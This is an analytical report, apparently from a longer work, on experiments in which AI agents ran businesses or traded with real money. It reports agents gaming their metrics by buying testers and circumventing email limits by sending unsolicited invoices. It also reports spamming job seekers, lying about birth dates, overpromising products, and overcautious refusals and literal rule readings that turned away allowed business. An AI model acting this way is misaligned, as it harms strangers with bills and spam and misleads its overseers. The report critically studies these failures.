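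## Bottleneck Labs: agents told to make money with an unlocked computer

After people complained, AI Digest told its agents to stop writing to strangers. Bottleneck Labs, a young company that tests AI agents, did not set that rule. In July 2026 it gave one agent 24 hours to grow an existing phone app, and in August it gave seven agents 72 hours each to make as much money as they could. No run brought in money from a customer, although two of the seven agents billed people who had ordered nothing.

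### A day to save a phone app

GutCheck is a toilet diary app for people with irritable bowel syndrome. It had 61 users when Bottleneck Labs handed it to Saul, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Saul had a Mac mini with the administrator's password, a new email account, $250 in the bank, $100 on a virtual card and unlimited use of the model. Saul could also change any of the app's code. The team had arranged the App Store permissions in advance so that Apple's human checks would not delay Saul, and the team's software regularly sent the model a message telling it to continue.

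Bottleneck Labs summarises its instruction as "Grow this business as much as possible, now." *GPT-5.6当老板* ("GPT-5.6 becomes the boss") (褚, 2026) gives the full prompt in Chinese, which put far more pressure on the agent. The company told Saul that this was the last review of the business. If revenue and users had not grown markedly after 24 hours, it would shut the business for good and sell its assets. Neither money left in the bank nor results after the deadline would count.

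Saul sensibly started by checking its cash, revenue, users, subscriptions and sources of new users. It made several useful changes to the code, but spent most of the day looking for an audience, because the browser tool Bottleneck Labs had installed got it blocked on almost every website. Later, Chrome used up all the Mac's memory and the machine froze, so Saul lost three hours, an eighth of the run. The company found no sign in the logs that Saul had noticed the problem.

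Email still worked, so Saul used it heavily. It sent what Bottleneck Labs describes as spam to people who had signed up to try early versions of the app through TestFlight, Apple's testing service. But it asked the founder of the patients' forum for permission before promoting anything there.

In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the app's price six times. It began with a reasonable offer of $4.99 for a year's subscription, aimed at people who already knew the app. A few hours later it cut the price again, and just before the deadline it made the app free. By then it was giving up revenue to gain installations, although Bottleneck Labs had asked for both. Saul finished with 66 users. The French trade report *Nous avons confié à GPT 5.6-Sol une vraie entreprise* credits it with five new customers, but there was no new revenue, so none of the five can have paid.

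### Did Saul buy fake users?

Saul paid for 50 testers from TestFi, a service that recruits people to try out apps, and wanted them to buy subscriptions as well. The testers were real people, although several headlines said that Saul had bought fake users or fake growth. TestFi did not deliver them in time.

Developers often pay testers, but this order was deceptive because Saul planned to use it to raise the user count that Bottleneck Labs would judge it on. Fifty testers would have taken the app from 61 users to more than 110, and any subscriptions they bought would have looked like demand from the public.

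Both of Saul's cards failed, mainly because of technical faults, and Saul needed three hours of emails to persuade TestFi to accept a bank transfer. According to 褚, the 24 hours ran out just as TestFi was about to send the app to its testers, so the five new users must have come from elsewhere, perhaps Saul's emails, the forum or the price cuts. Bottleneck Labs had some reason to admire Saul's persistence, but those three hours, and all the money Saul spent that day, went on testing that could not begin before the deadline.

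### Where the $447 went

Saul's cash fell from $350 to $250.50, which matches the $99.50 it paid for testers. The other $347.50 of the reported loss was most likely the cost of inference, since Bottleneck Labs counted both inference and purchases in the losses for its second experiment.

The size of the bill also makes sense once discounts are included. Saul's run used 320.7 million input tokens, or about 284,000 per tool call, because an agent usually resends much of its history to the model each time it acts. Osmani, a software engineer who wrote about the model's launch, gives its price as $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At full price, the input alone would have cost about $1,600. But AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, often a tenth of the normal price. If a tenth of Saul's input was new and OpenAI gave that discount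 on the rest, the input cost about $305. The remaining $43 of the bill would pay for about 1.4 million output tokens, a plausible amount for a day's work.

### Seven models with $300 each

In its second experiment, published in September, Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven models a Mac mini, a bank account with $300, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. It also fixed a weakness of the first run by supplying browser tools that could get past CAPTCHAs. The agents had no existing product to sell. Their instruction was "Make as much money as you can, starting now."

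The agents relied mostly on email and bought so little advertising that their ads appeared only 76 times in total. They had 11 genuine visitors. Even if all of them came from the 2,797 emails the agents sent, that is one visitor for every 254 emails.

This result makes blocked websites a less convincing explanation for the first failure, because the seven agents had better browsers and three times as long, and still reached hardly anyone. But they started with nothing, while Saul had inherited an app, a list of testers and 61 users, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the browser.

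GPT-5.6 Sol took part again, and Bottleneck Labs again called the agent Saul. This time it looked for something it could sell without inventing a product, and offered to repair a company's landing page, the first page a visitor sees, within 48 hours. It sent 20 messages, got no replies and switched to buying exposure.

### Invoices for work nobody ordered

The agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, which Bottleneck Labs called Quinn, had a more promising idea. Its business, CodeProbe, audited software projects on GitHub, where many programmers publish their code. Quinn wrote free reports on several projects and emailed them to the owners, hoping to sell a more thorough audit. At least one person, Vinh Nguyen, found his report useful and recommended CodeProbe on Twitter on August 10 in exchange for a free audit.

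Quinn then reached its email provider's limit on outgoing messages. It subscribed to a second provider and sent another 113 emails before that company temporarily blocked it too. Quinn next tried sending invoices, because Stripe emails each one to the customer. Those emails would not count against Quinn's limits and were likely to reach the inbox. Quinn sent 50 invoices, for between $49 and $599 each.

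In its reasoning, Quinn considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive, then decided that billing these people for a deeper audit was "a legitimate sales action" because they had already received a free one. But they had not asked for the free audit either, so Quinn was treating people it had only written to as if they had done business with it.

It had also first looked for a way to deliver advertisements, and seems to have largely overlooked how an invoice differs from an advertisement. A programmer can ignore an unwanted advertisement, but someone who gets a bill for $599 has to work out whether they owe the money, and in a larger company the accounts department might simply pay it. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run when recipients began to complain, and voided the invoices.

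The agent running on Grok 4.5 also reached a limit on its emails, noted that Stripe's invoices would get around it, and sent invoices totaling $81. Together, the two agents billed $12,431, the figure in Bottleneck Labs' headline.

### Three emails a day to job seekers

Grok's business rewrote résumés. The agent chose this business quickly, reasoning that people pay at once to solve that kind of problem, and did no marketing before sending emails. It collected about 780 email addresses from Hacker News, including 373 from a thread where job seekers post their details for employers. It offered the people on its list a free résumé keyword check and a paid rewrite.

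The job seekers were a good choice of potential customers, but they had published their addresses so that employers could reach them, and the agent kept emailing them after the first message. One started a public thread to ask whether anyone else was getting these emails, which they said arrived about three times a day. Others replied telling the agent to stop. Bottleneck Labs eventually halted this run as well.

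Even judged only by profit, the emails probably hurt the business. Many of its likely customers talk to each other on Hacker News, and a public complaint there would put off people the agent had not yet contacted. An owner who expected to be in business the following month would have had a reason to worry about that, but the agent had only three days.

Agents also sent unwanted email outside experiments. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes agents on a platform called iLands that did useless tasks and then begged for money. Quinn's audits were more useful, but the approach was similar. An agent can do work for almost nothing, send it to someone who did not want it and ask to be paid.

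### Agents that slept

Most of the seven agents slept through much of the run, and the one running on Meta's Muse took the longest single sleep. Saul had fewer chances to sleep in July because the software kept prompting it to continue.

Some waiting makes sense, because an agent that has just emailed a hundred people gains little by checking for replies every minute, and each check costs money. But the seven still had 83% of their money at the end, and an agent with no customers and most of its budget left could use the time to improve its product, try another kind of advertising or start a different business.

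A model trained on tasks with a clear end may treat a business as finished once it has sent its emails and is waiting for answers. Bottleneck Labs did not test this explanation, but could do so by waking some agents every hour, leaving others to sleep, and comparing what they tried.

Sleeping also saves money, so when no agent has any revenue, the best financial result goes to whichever did least.

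### The full cost of earning nothing

The table uses $2,833 for the seven agents' inference cost, the figure given in Build Fast with AI's *7 AI Agents Got $300 Each. They Earned $0* (2026). Bottleneck Labs gives around $2,800, but $2,833 fits better with the company's total of nearly $3,200.

| | Seven agents | Average per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cash at the start | $2,100.00 | $300.00 |
| Cash at the end | $1,740.20 | $248.60 |
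| Spent on goods and services | $359.80 | $51.40 |
| Inference | about $2,833 | about $405 |
| Total cost | about $3,193 | about $456 |
| Revenue from customers | $0 | $0 |

Including inference, the average agent cost more than the $300 it started with, so it would have run out of money before the three days ended if it had to pay for its own model.

An average agent needed $456 of income after fees to break even. At $49, the lowest price on Quinn's invoices, that means ten sales in three days, or 66 for all seven agents. They had 11 visitors in total, and if each had spent $49, the agents would have taken in $539, about a sixth of what they cost.

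Inference cost about $5.60 an hour for each agent, which is less than most employees earn. A business with even modest sales could afford that. But the cost per hour of actual work was higher, because the agents were idle so much of the time.

Token counts are a poor guide to this cost. Saul's July run used more input tokens than all seven later agents combined, 321 million against 274 million, but probably cost only an eighth as much. This is likely because the July count includes repeated text, which is cheap, and the later count leaves it out. Some of the seven models may also have been more expensive than Sol.

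### What the prompts encouraged

Readers of the July results argued over who was to blame for Saul's behaviour. Some compared the prompt to an office rule that a department loses any budget it does not spend by the end of the year. If unspent money is worthless and nothing after tomorrow counts, paying for testers and giving the app away are reasonable. Others replied that pressure does not excuse deception, since the agent could have said it could not do what Bottleneck Labs asked.

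*Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) found that pressure to recover losses could change which tools agents chose when running simulated small companies, many of which went bankrupt. The choices were often harmful and included dealings on the dark web. Bottleneck Labs never gave the same model a calmer prompt, so its runs can't show how much of Saul's behaviour came from the threat of closure. But employers also set impossible targets and threaten to close businesses. An agent that starts buying its own users in that situation is a problem for anyone who deploys it, even if a better prompt would have prevented it.

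Build Fast with AI calls the unsolicited invoices a failure of specification, meaning that the agents pursued the goal exactly as written. It adds that nobody told them not to bill strangers because no human would need telling. The second point weakens the first, because no list could cover every unacceptable way to get money. An agent that can safely run a business has to recognise most of them without help. Quinn came close to recognising this one when it considered whether the invoices were too aggressive.

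### Skill and restraint

The zero revenue is better evidence about these runs than about the models in general. Bottleneck Labs ran each model once in each setup, so a second run with Qwen might have produced no invoices, and a second run with a different model might have produced hundreds. It didn't test human founders with the same $300 and three days, and many of them would probably have earned nothing too. In July, faults in the company's own tools also took up much of the day.

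The company also had an interest in telling a good story. It chose which episodes to highlight, put the agent's lying and spamming in the headline of its first post, and invited readers of the second to sign up for news of further experiments. One reader called the July run an advertisement. However, readers can check the company's account of Quinn against the published logs, which include the models' reasoning.

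A more basic difficulty is that the runs test business skill and restraint together. Business skill includes finding something people want and getting them to pay for it. Restraint is the willingness to pass up money that an agent could get by pestering or misleading people. Bottleneck Labs put no limits on cold outreach (unrequested messages to strangers), and email cost the agents almost nothing. The limits they met came from the email companies, and two of the agents responded by finding another way to send.

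Under those conditions, an agent with no scruples has an advantage. Quinn's invoices averaged $247. If just two of the 50 recipients had paid before Bottleneck Labs stepped in, Quinn would have taken in $494, enough to cover an average agent's costs, including inference. It would have been the only one of the seven agents to earn anything from outsiders, and judged on revenue alone, it would have looked like the best at business. An agent that considered sending invoices and decided against it would have earned nothing, the same as an agent that sat idle for the whole run.

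Bottleneck Labs was clearly right to stop Quinn and Grok, but this gave the two most aggressive agents less time than the others, so we can't tell from their revenue whether spam and false invoices would have made money. An experimenter could report money from willing customers separately, and count how often each agent broke a rule or contacted people who had asked it to stop.

Another option is to forbid the easiest abuses from the start. Andon Labs banned cold outreach in its test of fifteen online businesses that November, as Faisal reports. Such a ban makes revenue a better measure of skill and lets experimenters see whether an agent obeys an explicit rule, but they can no longer see how it would treat strangers without the ban.

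## Make Me a Million-Bench: fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs had banned cold outreach, so the fifteen businesses mostly relied on paid advertising to find customers. All 12 sales came through Google Ads. The advertising cost far more than the sales brought in, so GPT-6.2 Astra, which advertised least and sold nothing, finished first.

The test ran from November 30, the Monday after Thanksgiving, until about December 3, and Andon Labs published the results on December 5.

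### Tools and rules

Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on Pion, Andon Labs' platform for companies that agents run by themselves. Faisal reports that the businesses had debit cards and Stripe accounts as well as their $1,000 and online tools, and that the models could start sub-agents to do part of the work. The models had to think of something to sell, build a website and deal with any customers.

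Andon Labs set four rules:

- The businesses could not write to strangers to find customers.
- Customers had to be able to get their money back easily.
- The business had to deliver what it sold within 24 hours.
- It had to sell something a customer could not get by simply asking a chatbot.

The delivery rule suits a three-day test, since an order placed on the second day could be delivered before the test ended. It also excluded many ordinary online shops, probably including ones like AI Village's, because a printed shirt usually takes days to reach its buyer. The chatbot rule kept the models from selling plain text, the product they can make most easily. The résumé rewriting that Grok had offered in Bottleneck Labs' experiment would probably have broken that rule.

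Faisal writes that Andon Labs allowed no human help, but he also mentions tasks that models sent to a human. The ban may have covered only business decisions, and people may have been available for steps an agent could not or would not take.

### The fifteen results

These are the sales and losses on Andon Labs' results page:

| Model | Business | Sales | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Exhibit Volume | 0 | −$18 |
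| GPT-6.2 Astra | Shack Atlas | 0 | −$30 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nolan Drawing Office | 0 | −$64 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Jolly Take | 0 | −$81 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Gathered Portrait | 0 | −$254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Tacky & Bright | 0 | −$95 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Translated by Tomorrow | 1 | −$104 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Rescheck Desk | 4 | −$134 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Santa Picked Up | 4 | −$177 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Same Day Funeral Programs | 2 | −$503 |
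| Gemini 4 Neon | Pine & Crew | 0 | −$130 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | ClearLoad | 1 | −$265 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Hearthwish | 0 | −$273 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Giltpost | 0 | −$303 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | DayRun Print | 0 | −$311 |

Astra lost an average of $89 per business, Fable $203 and Neon $256. Together the fifteen businesses took in $825.91 and lost $2,742, so they spent about $3,570 of their $15,000. Like the agents in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, they finished with more than 80% of their money, so a lack of capital did not hold them back.

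Fable earned the most from two kinds of document that people need by a certain date. Builders paid Rescheck Desk $316 for reports on whether a building meets the energy code, which they need for a permit. The shop made four sales, so the price averaged $79 if all four were for these reports. Same Day Funeral Programs took $338 from two orders. Fable's other five sales, four at Santa Picked Up and one at Translated by Tomorrow, brought in about $44 in total. Neon's single sale, at ClearLoad, was for $128.

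The amounts are small, but these sales are better evidence of business skill than most payments to agents in earlier experiments, where many of the people paying were mainly interested in the AI. Andon Labs announced this test only after it was over, so few people can have bought anything to support it. Someone who clicks on an advertisement for funeral programs and pays $169 presumably needs them. Fable found a need, made a product and got strangers to pay for it within about three days.

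### Why the least active model came first

Andon Labs ranked the models by average profit. Each model's spending, calculated by adding its revenue to its losses, was about $1,711 for Fable, $1,410 for Neon and $447 for Astra. Fable got back 41 cents for each dollar it spent, Neon nine cents and Astra nothing. Astra ranked first because it spent the least. All fifteen businesses lost money, so an agent that spent none of its $1,000 would have done better than any of them.

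Astra came fairly close to doing that. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising, or about $325 in total. Andon Labs wrote that Astra won by "calculating that doing nothing was the most profitable strategy". According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) ("AI opens 15 real companies: 77 hours, 12 orders, none profitable"), the lab added that Astra had based this conclusion more on pessimism than on data.

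A rough calculation supports the lab. Fable's 11 sales at a conversion rate of 1.7% imply about 650 clicks. If nearly all of its spending went on advertising, each click cost about $2.64. At that price, Astra's $325 would have bought about 123 clicks. A seller with Fable's conversion rate would expect two sales from that many clicks and would have roughly a one in eight chance of getting none. Astra's lack of sales was therefore very weak evidence about whether its ideas were any good.

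Astra also turned away willing customers whose orders it could have filled, because it read the 24-hour rule too literally. Faisal's example is a Santa actor who was available within the time limit. The actor sounds more like a supplier than a customer, but either way Astra gave up business that the rules allowed, so some of its pessimism was self-fulfilling.

Fable's results suggest that Astra would have lost more if it had advertised more, so its decision not to was right for the contest, even if its reasons were poor. The same decision would often be wrong for a real business. An owner who spends $200 on advertisements and makes one sale learns something about the product, the price and the website that can be useful for years. Astra had at most three days to use anything it learned. If the only goal is a high final balance, a model should spend less on finding out whether its business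 works when the contest is shorter.

An earlier version of Astra, GPT-6 Astra, topped the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulated vending business that runs for a year. Astra's passivity here may therefore have had more to do with this contest than with the model.

Ranking by revenue would have caused the opposite problem, by encouraging models to buy sales at a loss. Same Day Funeral Programs had the highest revenue of the fifteen businesses and also the biggest loss, because it spent about $841 to take in $338. Andon Labs could keep profit as the measure and run the businesses for several months. A model that tested its ideas early would then have time to benefit, and one that did nothing would probably fall behind any that found a profitable product.

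### How much of the ranking is luck?

Each model ran only five businesses, and their results varied a lot. Fable's average loss was $54 smaller than Neon's. We can judge whether that gap is meaningful by comparing it with its *standard error*, which is roughly how much the gap would typically vary by chance if Andon Labs repeated the test.

The calculation starts from the standard deviation, a measure of how widely results are spread. It is $171 for Fable's five businesses and $73 for Neon's. Squaring each, dividing by the number of businesses, adding the two and taking the square root gives

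√(171²/5 + 73²/5) ≈ $83.

The gap between Fable and Neon is smaller than its standard error, so the test does not establish which is better at making a profit. Researchers usually want a gap to be at least twice its standard error before they treat it as real, and a little more with so few businesses.

It doesn't establish that Astra beat Fable either, because that gap is $113 with a standard error of $88. Only the gap between Astra and Neon is convincing, at $167 with a standard error of $54. Fable could belong anywhere in the order, largely because of one business, Same Day Funeral Programs. Without it, Fable's average loss would have been under $130.

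These figures treat each business as an independent trial, so they probably understate the uncertainty. All fifteen businesses traded in the same three days, and one model may tend to have similar ideas each time. Even if the trials were independent, Andon Labs would need about 48 businesses per model to confirm a gap of $54. At the losses seen here, 48 businesses each from Fable and Neon would lose about $22,000 in total, not counting inference, which Andon Labs could afford given that it has committed $100,000 to a gift shop.

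### How close was Fable to breaking even?

An advertiser's *conversion rate* is the share of people clicking on an advertisement who then buy. Faisal says Fable's rate was 1.7% and that the typical rate for advertising run by people is about 4%.

Suppose Fable had spent the same $1,711 and received the same number of clicks, but 4% of those people had bought something. Its sales would have risen from 11 to about 26. At the same average price, its revenue would have risen from $698 to

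$697.91 × 4 ÷ 1.7 ≈ $1,642.

Fable would then have lost about $69 in all, or $14 per business, and would easily have taken first place from Astra. It would have needed a conversion rate of about 4.2% to break even.

This estimate assumes that the extra customers would have spent as much as the real ones and that filling their orders would have cost nothing. The second assumption is too generous, since Stripe charges fees and funeral programs ordered on paper have to be printed.

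The 4% figure may also be a hard standard for a website that is one day old. Established businesses have reviews and have had time to improve their advertisements. Advertisers also often count a phone call or a completed form as a conversion, while Fable's rate counts only purchases. But bad luck alone is unlikely to explain the difference, because 11 sales from about 650 clicks suggest an underlying rate between about 0.9% and 3%.

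Fable's businesses also differed in ways the average doesn't show. Rescheck Desk spent about $450 to take in $316. Two more orders at $79 would have made it profitable, if the reports cost nothing extra to produce. Santa Picked Up spent at least $44 to get each of its four orders, which brought in at most $11 each. A 4% rate would have more than doubled its orders but still left it with a loss.

So Fable's choice of product mattered as well as its conversion rate. On average, it spent $156 on advertising for each sale, and even at a 4% conversion rate it would have spent $66. A business that gets all its customers this way cannot make a profit on $11 orders unless customers come back. Fable could have worked this out from the first day's clicks and raised the price or moved the advertising money to the reports for builders.

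### Terms of service and birth dates

The models also responded differently when a website required something that an AI cannot straightforwardly provide. Astra refused to accept terms of service on behalf of a business. Most online services require users to accept their terms before opening an account, so a person might have to complete even a routine sign-up. Astra filed 21 requests for human help.

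The concern behind this is reasonable, since terms of service can commit a company to fees or legal obligations, and its owner may not want an AI to agree to them. But an agent that can't agree to anything can't open accounts, and Andon Labs had set up these businesses for the agents to run. The owner could settle this by telling the agent in advance which kinds of agreement it may accept and up to what cost.

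Neon was the most independent of the three models and completed tasks that the other two passed to a human. It also twice entered made-up birth dates on sign-up forms. Fable refused to do this and called it "a false statement about identity".

Websites often ask for a birth date to check that a user is old enough to sign up. An AI agent has no birth date, so it can answer honestly only by asking for help or by using the details of a person who has agreed to it. Neon gave a false answer, much as the App Store agent made up a phone number. A simple count of requests for help would make both agents look more capable as a result. A better count would separate the obstacles an agent got past honestly from those it passed by lying.

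Neon's independence did not help its finances, since it made one sale and had the largest average loss. Fable sold the most, with 11 sales, and refused to lie about its age by giving a false date. There were too few businesses to show that honesty doesn't hurt sales.

Neon also promised customers products it did not yet have, before it knew whether it could deliver them. This is nearly the reverse of Astra's mistake, which was to turn down work it could have delivered in time. A shopkeeper would check with the supplier before answering, and Anthropic had to write that habit into the instructions for its office shop. The refund rule limited what Neon's customers could lose, but a refund is not much use to someone who needed the product that day.

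Neither Faisal nor 新智元 reports that any of the businesses broke the ban on cold outreach. Some of the agents that Bottleneck Labs tested without such a ban had sent strangers spam emails and invoices. The models were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a ban can easily prevent much of that behavior. The agents then have to reach people some other way, and Fable's advertising worked much better than those emails had.

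### Three days in the Christmas season

Seventy-seven hours is a very short time in which to judge a business. Each business had to pay for its setup and first advertisements right away, and any customer who came back a week later did not count. This matters most for Rescheck Desk, because a builder may need a new report for each house. If a few of its customers returned without clicking on another advertisement, the business could become profitable even if Fable got no better at selling.

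Some people also click on an advertisement and buy days later. *Building an AI agent for ad management* (Newman, 2026) lists this delay, called conversion lag, among the difficulties of building an agent that a company can trust with its advertising. An agent that looks at the figures too early may stop a campaign that was about to work. Fable probably lost few sales of same-day funeral programs because of the delay, since people need them immediately, but it could have mattered more for the businesses that sold gifts.

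The results are harder to apply to the rest of the year because the launch fell on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest days for online shopping. Many people were looking for presents, which should have helped a business like Santa Picked Up. But large retailers were also buying advertisements, which tends to raise the price of a click. A run in February would remove both effects and show whether the models still chose businesses that suited the season.

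The published losses leave out inference costs, which averaged $5.60 an hour for Bottleneck Labs' seven agents. At that rate, 77 hours would cost about $430 per business, or roughly $6,500 for all fifteen, more than twice their reported losses. Fable's average loss would rise from $203 to more than $630. The real cost could be much higher or lower, since the models were newer and could start sub-agents. But a business that broke even on its published accounts would almost certainly have lost money after paying for inference.

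Andon Labs concluded that the best models cannot yet run a profitable business by themselves but are getting close. Fable's results give that some support, but only if the cost of inference is excluded. Rescheck Desk needed about six orders to cover its other costs and fell two short. It would have needed another six to cover its $430 of inference. Neon got back less than a tenth of what it spent, and Astra hardly tried.

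The test also had no human teams. Few people could think of a business, build it and make a profit within 77 hours if they couldn't write to potential customers, and many would lose more than $89 trying. The 4% conversion rate is the only human figure in the published results, and it describes advertising in general, not new businesses under these rules. Andon Labs could give some experienced online sellers the same $1,000 and three days, and publish the hours they worked alongside their accounts. If most of them also lost a few hundred dollars, the fifteen losses would be stronger evidence that the contest is hard than that the models are bad at business.

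## Trading contests and gifts of cryptocurrency

Andon Labs' fifteen online businesses spent most of their money looking for customers. Traders don't have to look for them, because an exchange nearly always has someone willing to buy or sell. In autumn 2025 Nof1, a startup that studies AI in financial markets, gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency in a contest called Alpha Arena. Two made money and four lost heavily, but the contest was too short to show whether the winners had any skill. A year earlier, a chatbot account called Truth Terminal had received far more money than any of the six models made, mostly because people found it funny.

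### Six models and four permitted actions

The first season ran from October 18 to November 3, 2025. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the rules. The models traded *perpetual futures*, contracts that track the price of a coin and never expire. A trader can go *long*, which pays if the price rises, or *short*, which pays if it falls. Every two or three minutes, Nof1's software sent each model recent prices, trading volumes and the state of its account. The model could then open a long or short position, or hold or close an existing one. It also chose the size of each position and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. It got no news and had no record of its earlier decisions beyond the positions it still held.

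This is much narrower than running a business. Nof1 had already opened and funded the accounts and connected them to the exchange, and the models did not have to choose a product, find buyers or deliver anything. But trading is harder in one way. A poorly managed office fridge will still sell some snacks, while a trader with no skill should expect to lose money, because one side's gain on these contracts is the other side's loss and both pay fees.

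The balances below come from the profits and losses in Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*:

| Model | Final balance | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,232 | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $6,919 | −31% |
| Grok 4 | $5,469 | −45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $4,329 | −57% |
| GPT-5 | $3,733 | −63% |

Together, the models lost 28% of their money. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives a different set of balances, shared by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang. The two sets agree on the two winners but differ by about $400 to $1,300 for each loser.

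Gemini made 238 trades and Claude 38. Qwen made 43, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026) ("What did Alpha Arena's two seasons of putting AI models into real financial markets test?"). Yet Qwen paid more in fees than Gemini, $1,654 against $1,331, because it took much larger positions. Gemini would have lost more than $4,300 even without fees, so most of its loss came from its choice of trades, though Sina partly blames the cost of trading so often.

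In trial runs before the contest, the models traded so often that fees wiped out their small gains. Nof1 then rewrote the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and let the models use leverage, so their bold trading was partly a result of Nof1's choices.

### What leverage does to an account

*Leverage* lets a trader hold a position worth more than the money put up for it. Nof1 published one of Claude's trades as an example. Claude went long on 0.62 bitcoin at a price of $108,026 per bitcoin, a position worth about $67,000. At a leverage of 20, it had to put up only about $3,350 of the roughly $10,300 in its account. Less than 16 hours later, bitcoin had risen 2.8% to Claude's target of $111,000, and the position closed automatically with a profit of about $1,840 before fees, which increased the whole account by 18%.

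Claude had set its position to close if bitcoin fell 1.5%, which would have cost it about $1,030, or a tenth of the account. Without that limit, the exchange would have forcibly closed the position after a fall of about 4%, which can happen in a day.

Nof1 allowed leverage partly because it speeds up outcomes and so gives quicker feedback. But leverage multiplies the effects of luck and skill equally, so faster changes in a balance don't reveal skill any sooner.

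### Skill and luck over 17 days

Suppose a trader with no skill bets the whole account once a day, at a leverage of five, on a coin that is equally likely to rise or fall by 1%. Each day the account grows or shrinks by 5%. To match Qwen's 22% after 17 days, the trader must guess right at least 11 times, since

1.05¹¹ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 1.26,

while ten correct guesses give a gain of only 14%. The chance of 11 or more correct guesses is about one in six. If six such traders bet independently, the chance that at least one of them matches Qwen is

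1 − (5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.67.

So a contest between six people tossing coins would produce a winner as good as Qwen about two times in three. The real models were not independent, because they all traded the same six cryptocurrencies, and they did not all use the same leverage. The example shows only that a single good result is weak evidence.

In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) ran a more realistic simulation of random trading, with the same coins and similar leverage. He began it around October 27, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both doubled their money. About 10% of his random traders did as well as the leading model. At that rate, the chance that at least one of six independent contestants would do that well by luck is nearly even. By the time Ross published, the market had turned, and none of the final balances looked better than random either. DeepSeek was still up 46% at the end of October, according to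 Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* (2025), but finished a few days later up 5%.

A skilled trader would be just as hard to recognize. Suppose the trader in the example gained 1% a day on average, a huge advantage that would turn $10,000 into about $11,800 in 17 days. The daily results would still swing by about 5% either way, so the standard error of the average would be 5%/√17, or about 1.2%, which is larger than the advantage. It would take about 100 days for the advantage to reach twice its standard error.

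### Longer and repeated tests

Running the same model many times gives better evidence. Wang (2026) replayed three periods of the US stock market for six models, in 91 runs, in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. On average, two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices) ended 5.2 percentage points apart. The best and worst models in the 2026 period were only 8.7 points apart. Leverage would have widened both gaps, but these agents bought shares without it.

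None of the 91 runs had a significant *alpha*, the return left after subtracting what the portfolio would have earned from the market and from common styles such as buying recent winners. The shares the agents chose also did about as well as random shares from the same sector. But the agents followed rules reliably. When Wang told one to keep 30% of its money in cash in uncertain markets, it cut its shareholdings by about 30 percentage points in all six comparisons. Similarly, the agent running Anthropic's office shop learned little from a month of losses, but a written procedure then improved its prices.

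Wang tested mostly small and mid-sized models, so stronger ones might do better. *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had nine leading models write trading strategies for Chinese shares using data from 2022 and 2023, then tested the strategies on data from 2024. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but no model beat a portfolio that held equal amounts of every share in the market.

Nof1's second round, Season 1.5, ran for two weeks from November 20, 2025. Eight models traded tokens that tracked US technology shares, in four versions of the contest with $10,000 per model in each. One version imposed strict loss limits, another showed the models their rivals' results, and a third lifted the cap on leverage. ThinkAdvisor (2026), reprinting a Bloomberg report, says the models lost about a third of the money and only six of the 32 accounts made a profit. Grok 4.20 did best. According to Sina,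 it gained 35% in the version that showed rivals' results and 12% across all four.

Grok made 158 trades in the version where it did so well, while Qwen made 1,418. Qwen had won the first season with 43 trades over a similar period. Azhang has said that the models show consistent biases, "something like an investing 'personality'", but how often Qwen trades depends heavily on the market and the instructions. *When Agents Trade* (2025), a test in live markets, similarly found that the software around a model affected results more than the choice of model did.

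Sina reports that Season 2 had not started as of November 27, 2026. Nof1 plans to enter models it has trained itself and give them web search and more time to reason. Other groups have also run contests. Jim Moran, who writes the finance blog Flat Circle, tracked 11 of them and found that each had at least one profitable model, but the median model made money in only two contests. News about a contest's winner therefore gives far too favorable a picture of how models usually perform.

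These contests show that a model can run a funded trading account for weeks without help, but not that it can make the account grow. A model with a lasting advantage in trading would matter more than a successful AI shopkeeper, because it could earn money without customers or staff and expand by placing larger orders, at least until those orders moved prices. Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, argues that anyone who builds such an agent will keep quiet about it. Public contests are therefore weak evidence that nobody has built one.

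Nof1 gained much more from the contests than its models did. In May 2026, the investor SUI Group announced that it had co-led a $15 million funding round for the startup. It said the experiments had drawn more than 50 million views on social media.

### A chatbot asks for $50,000

Truth Terminal similarly attracted money with hardly any business behind it. Andy Ayrey, an artist and web designer in New Zealand, launched the account on X, formerly Twitter, in June 2024. It grew out of an experiment in which he let chatbots talk to each other endlessly. *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025) recounts that one conversation, with some goading from Ayrey, produced a mock religious text about an obscene internet image called Goatse. Truth Terminal posted about this religion, along with jokes and philosophical musings.

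Helm, a journalist at The Information, writes that the account had only a few dozen followers when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen began chatting with it. International Business Times' *Permissionless Funding* reports that the bot told him it wanted its own processor, money for "AI tunings" and $20,000 to $30,000 for financial security. Andreessen called the terms acceptable and sent about $50,000 in bitcoin on July 9, 2024. That was about sixty times what Andon Labs' fifteen businesses later received from customers.

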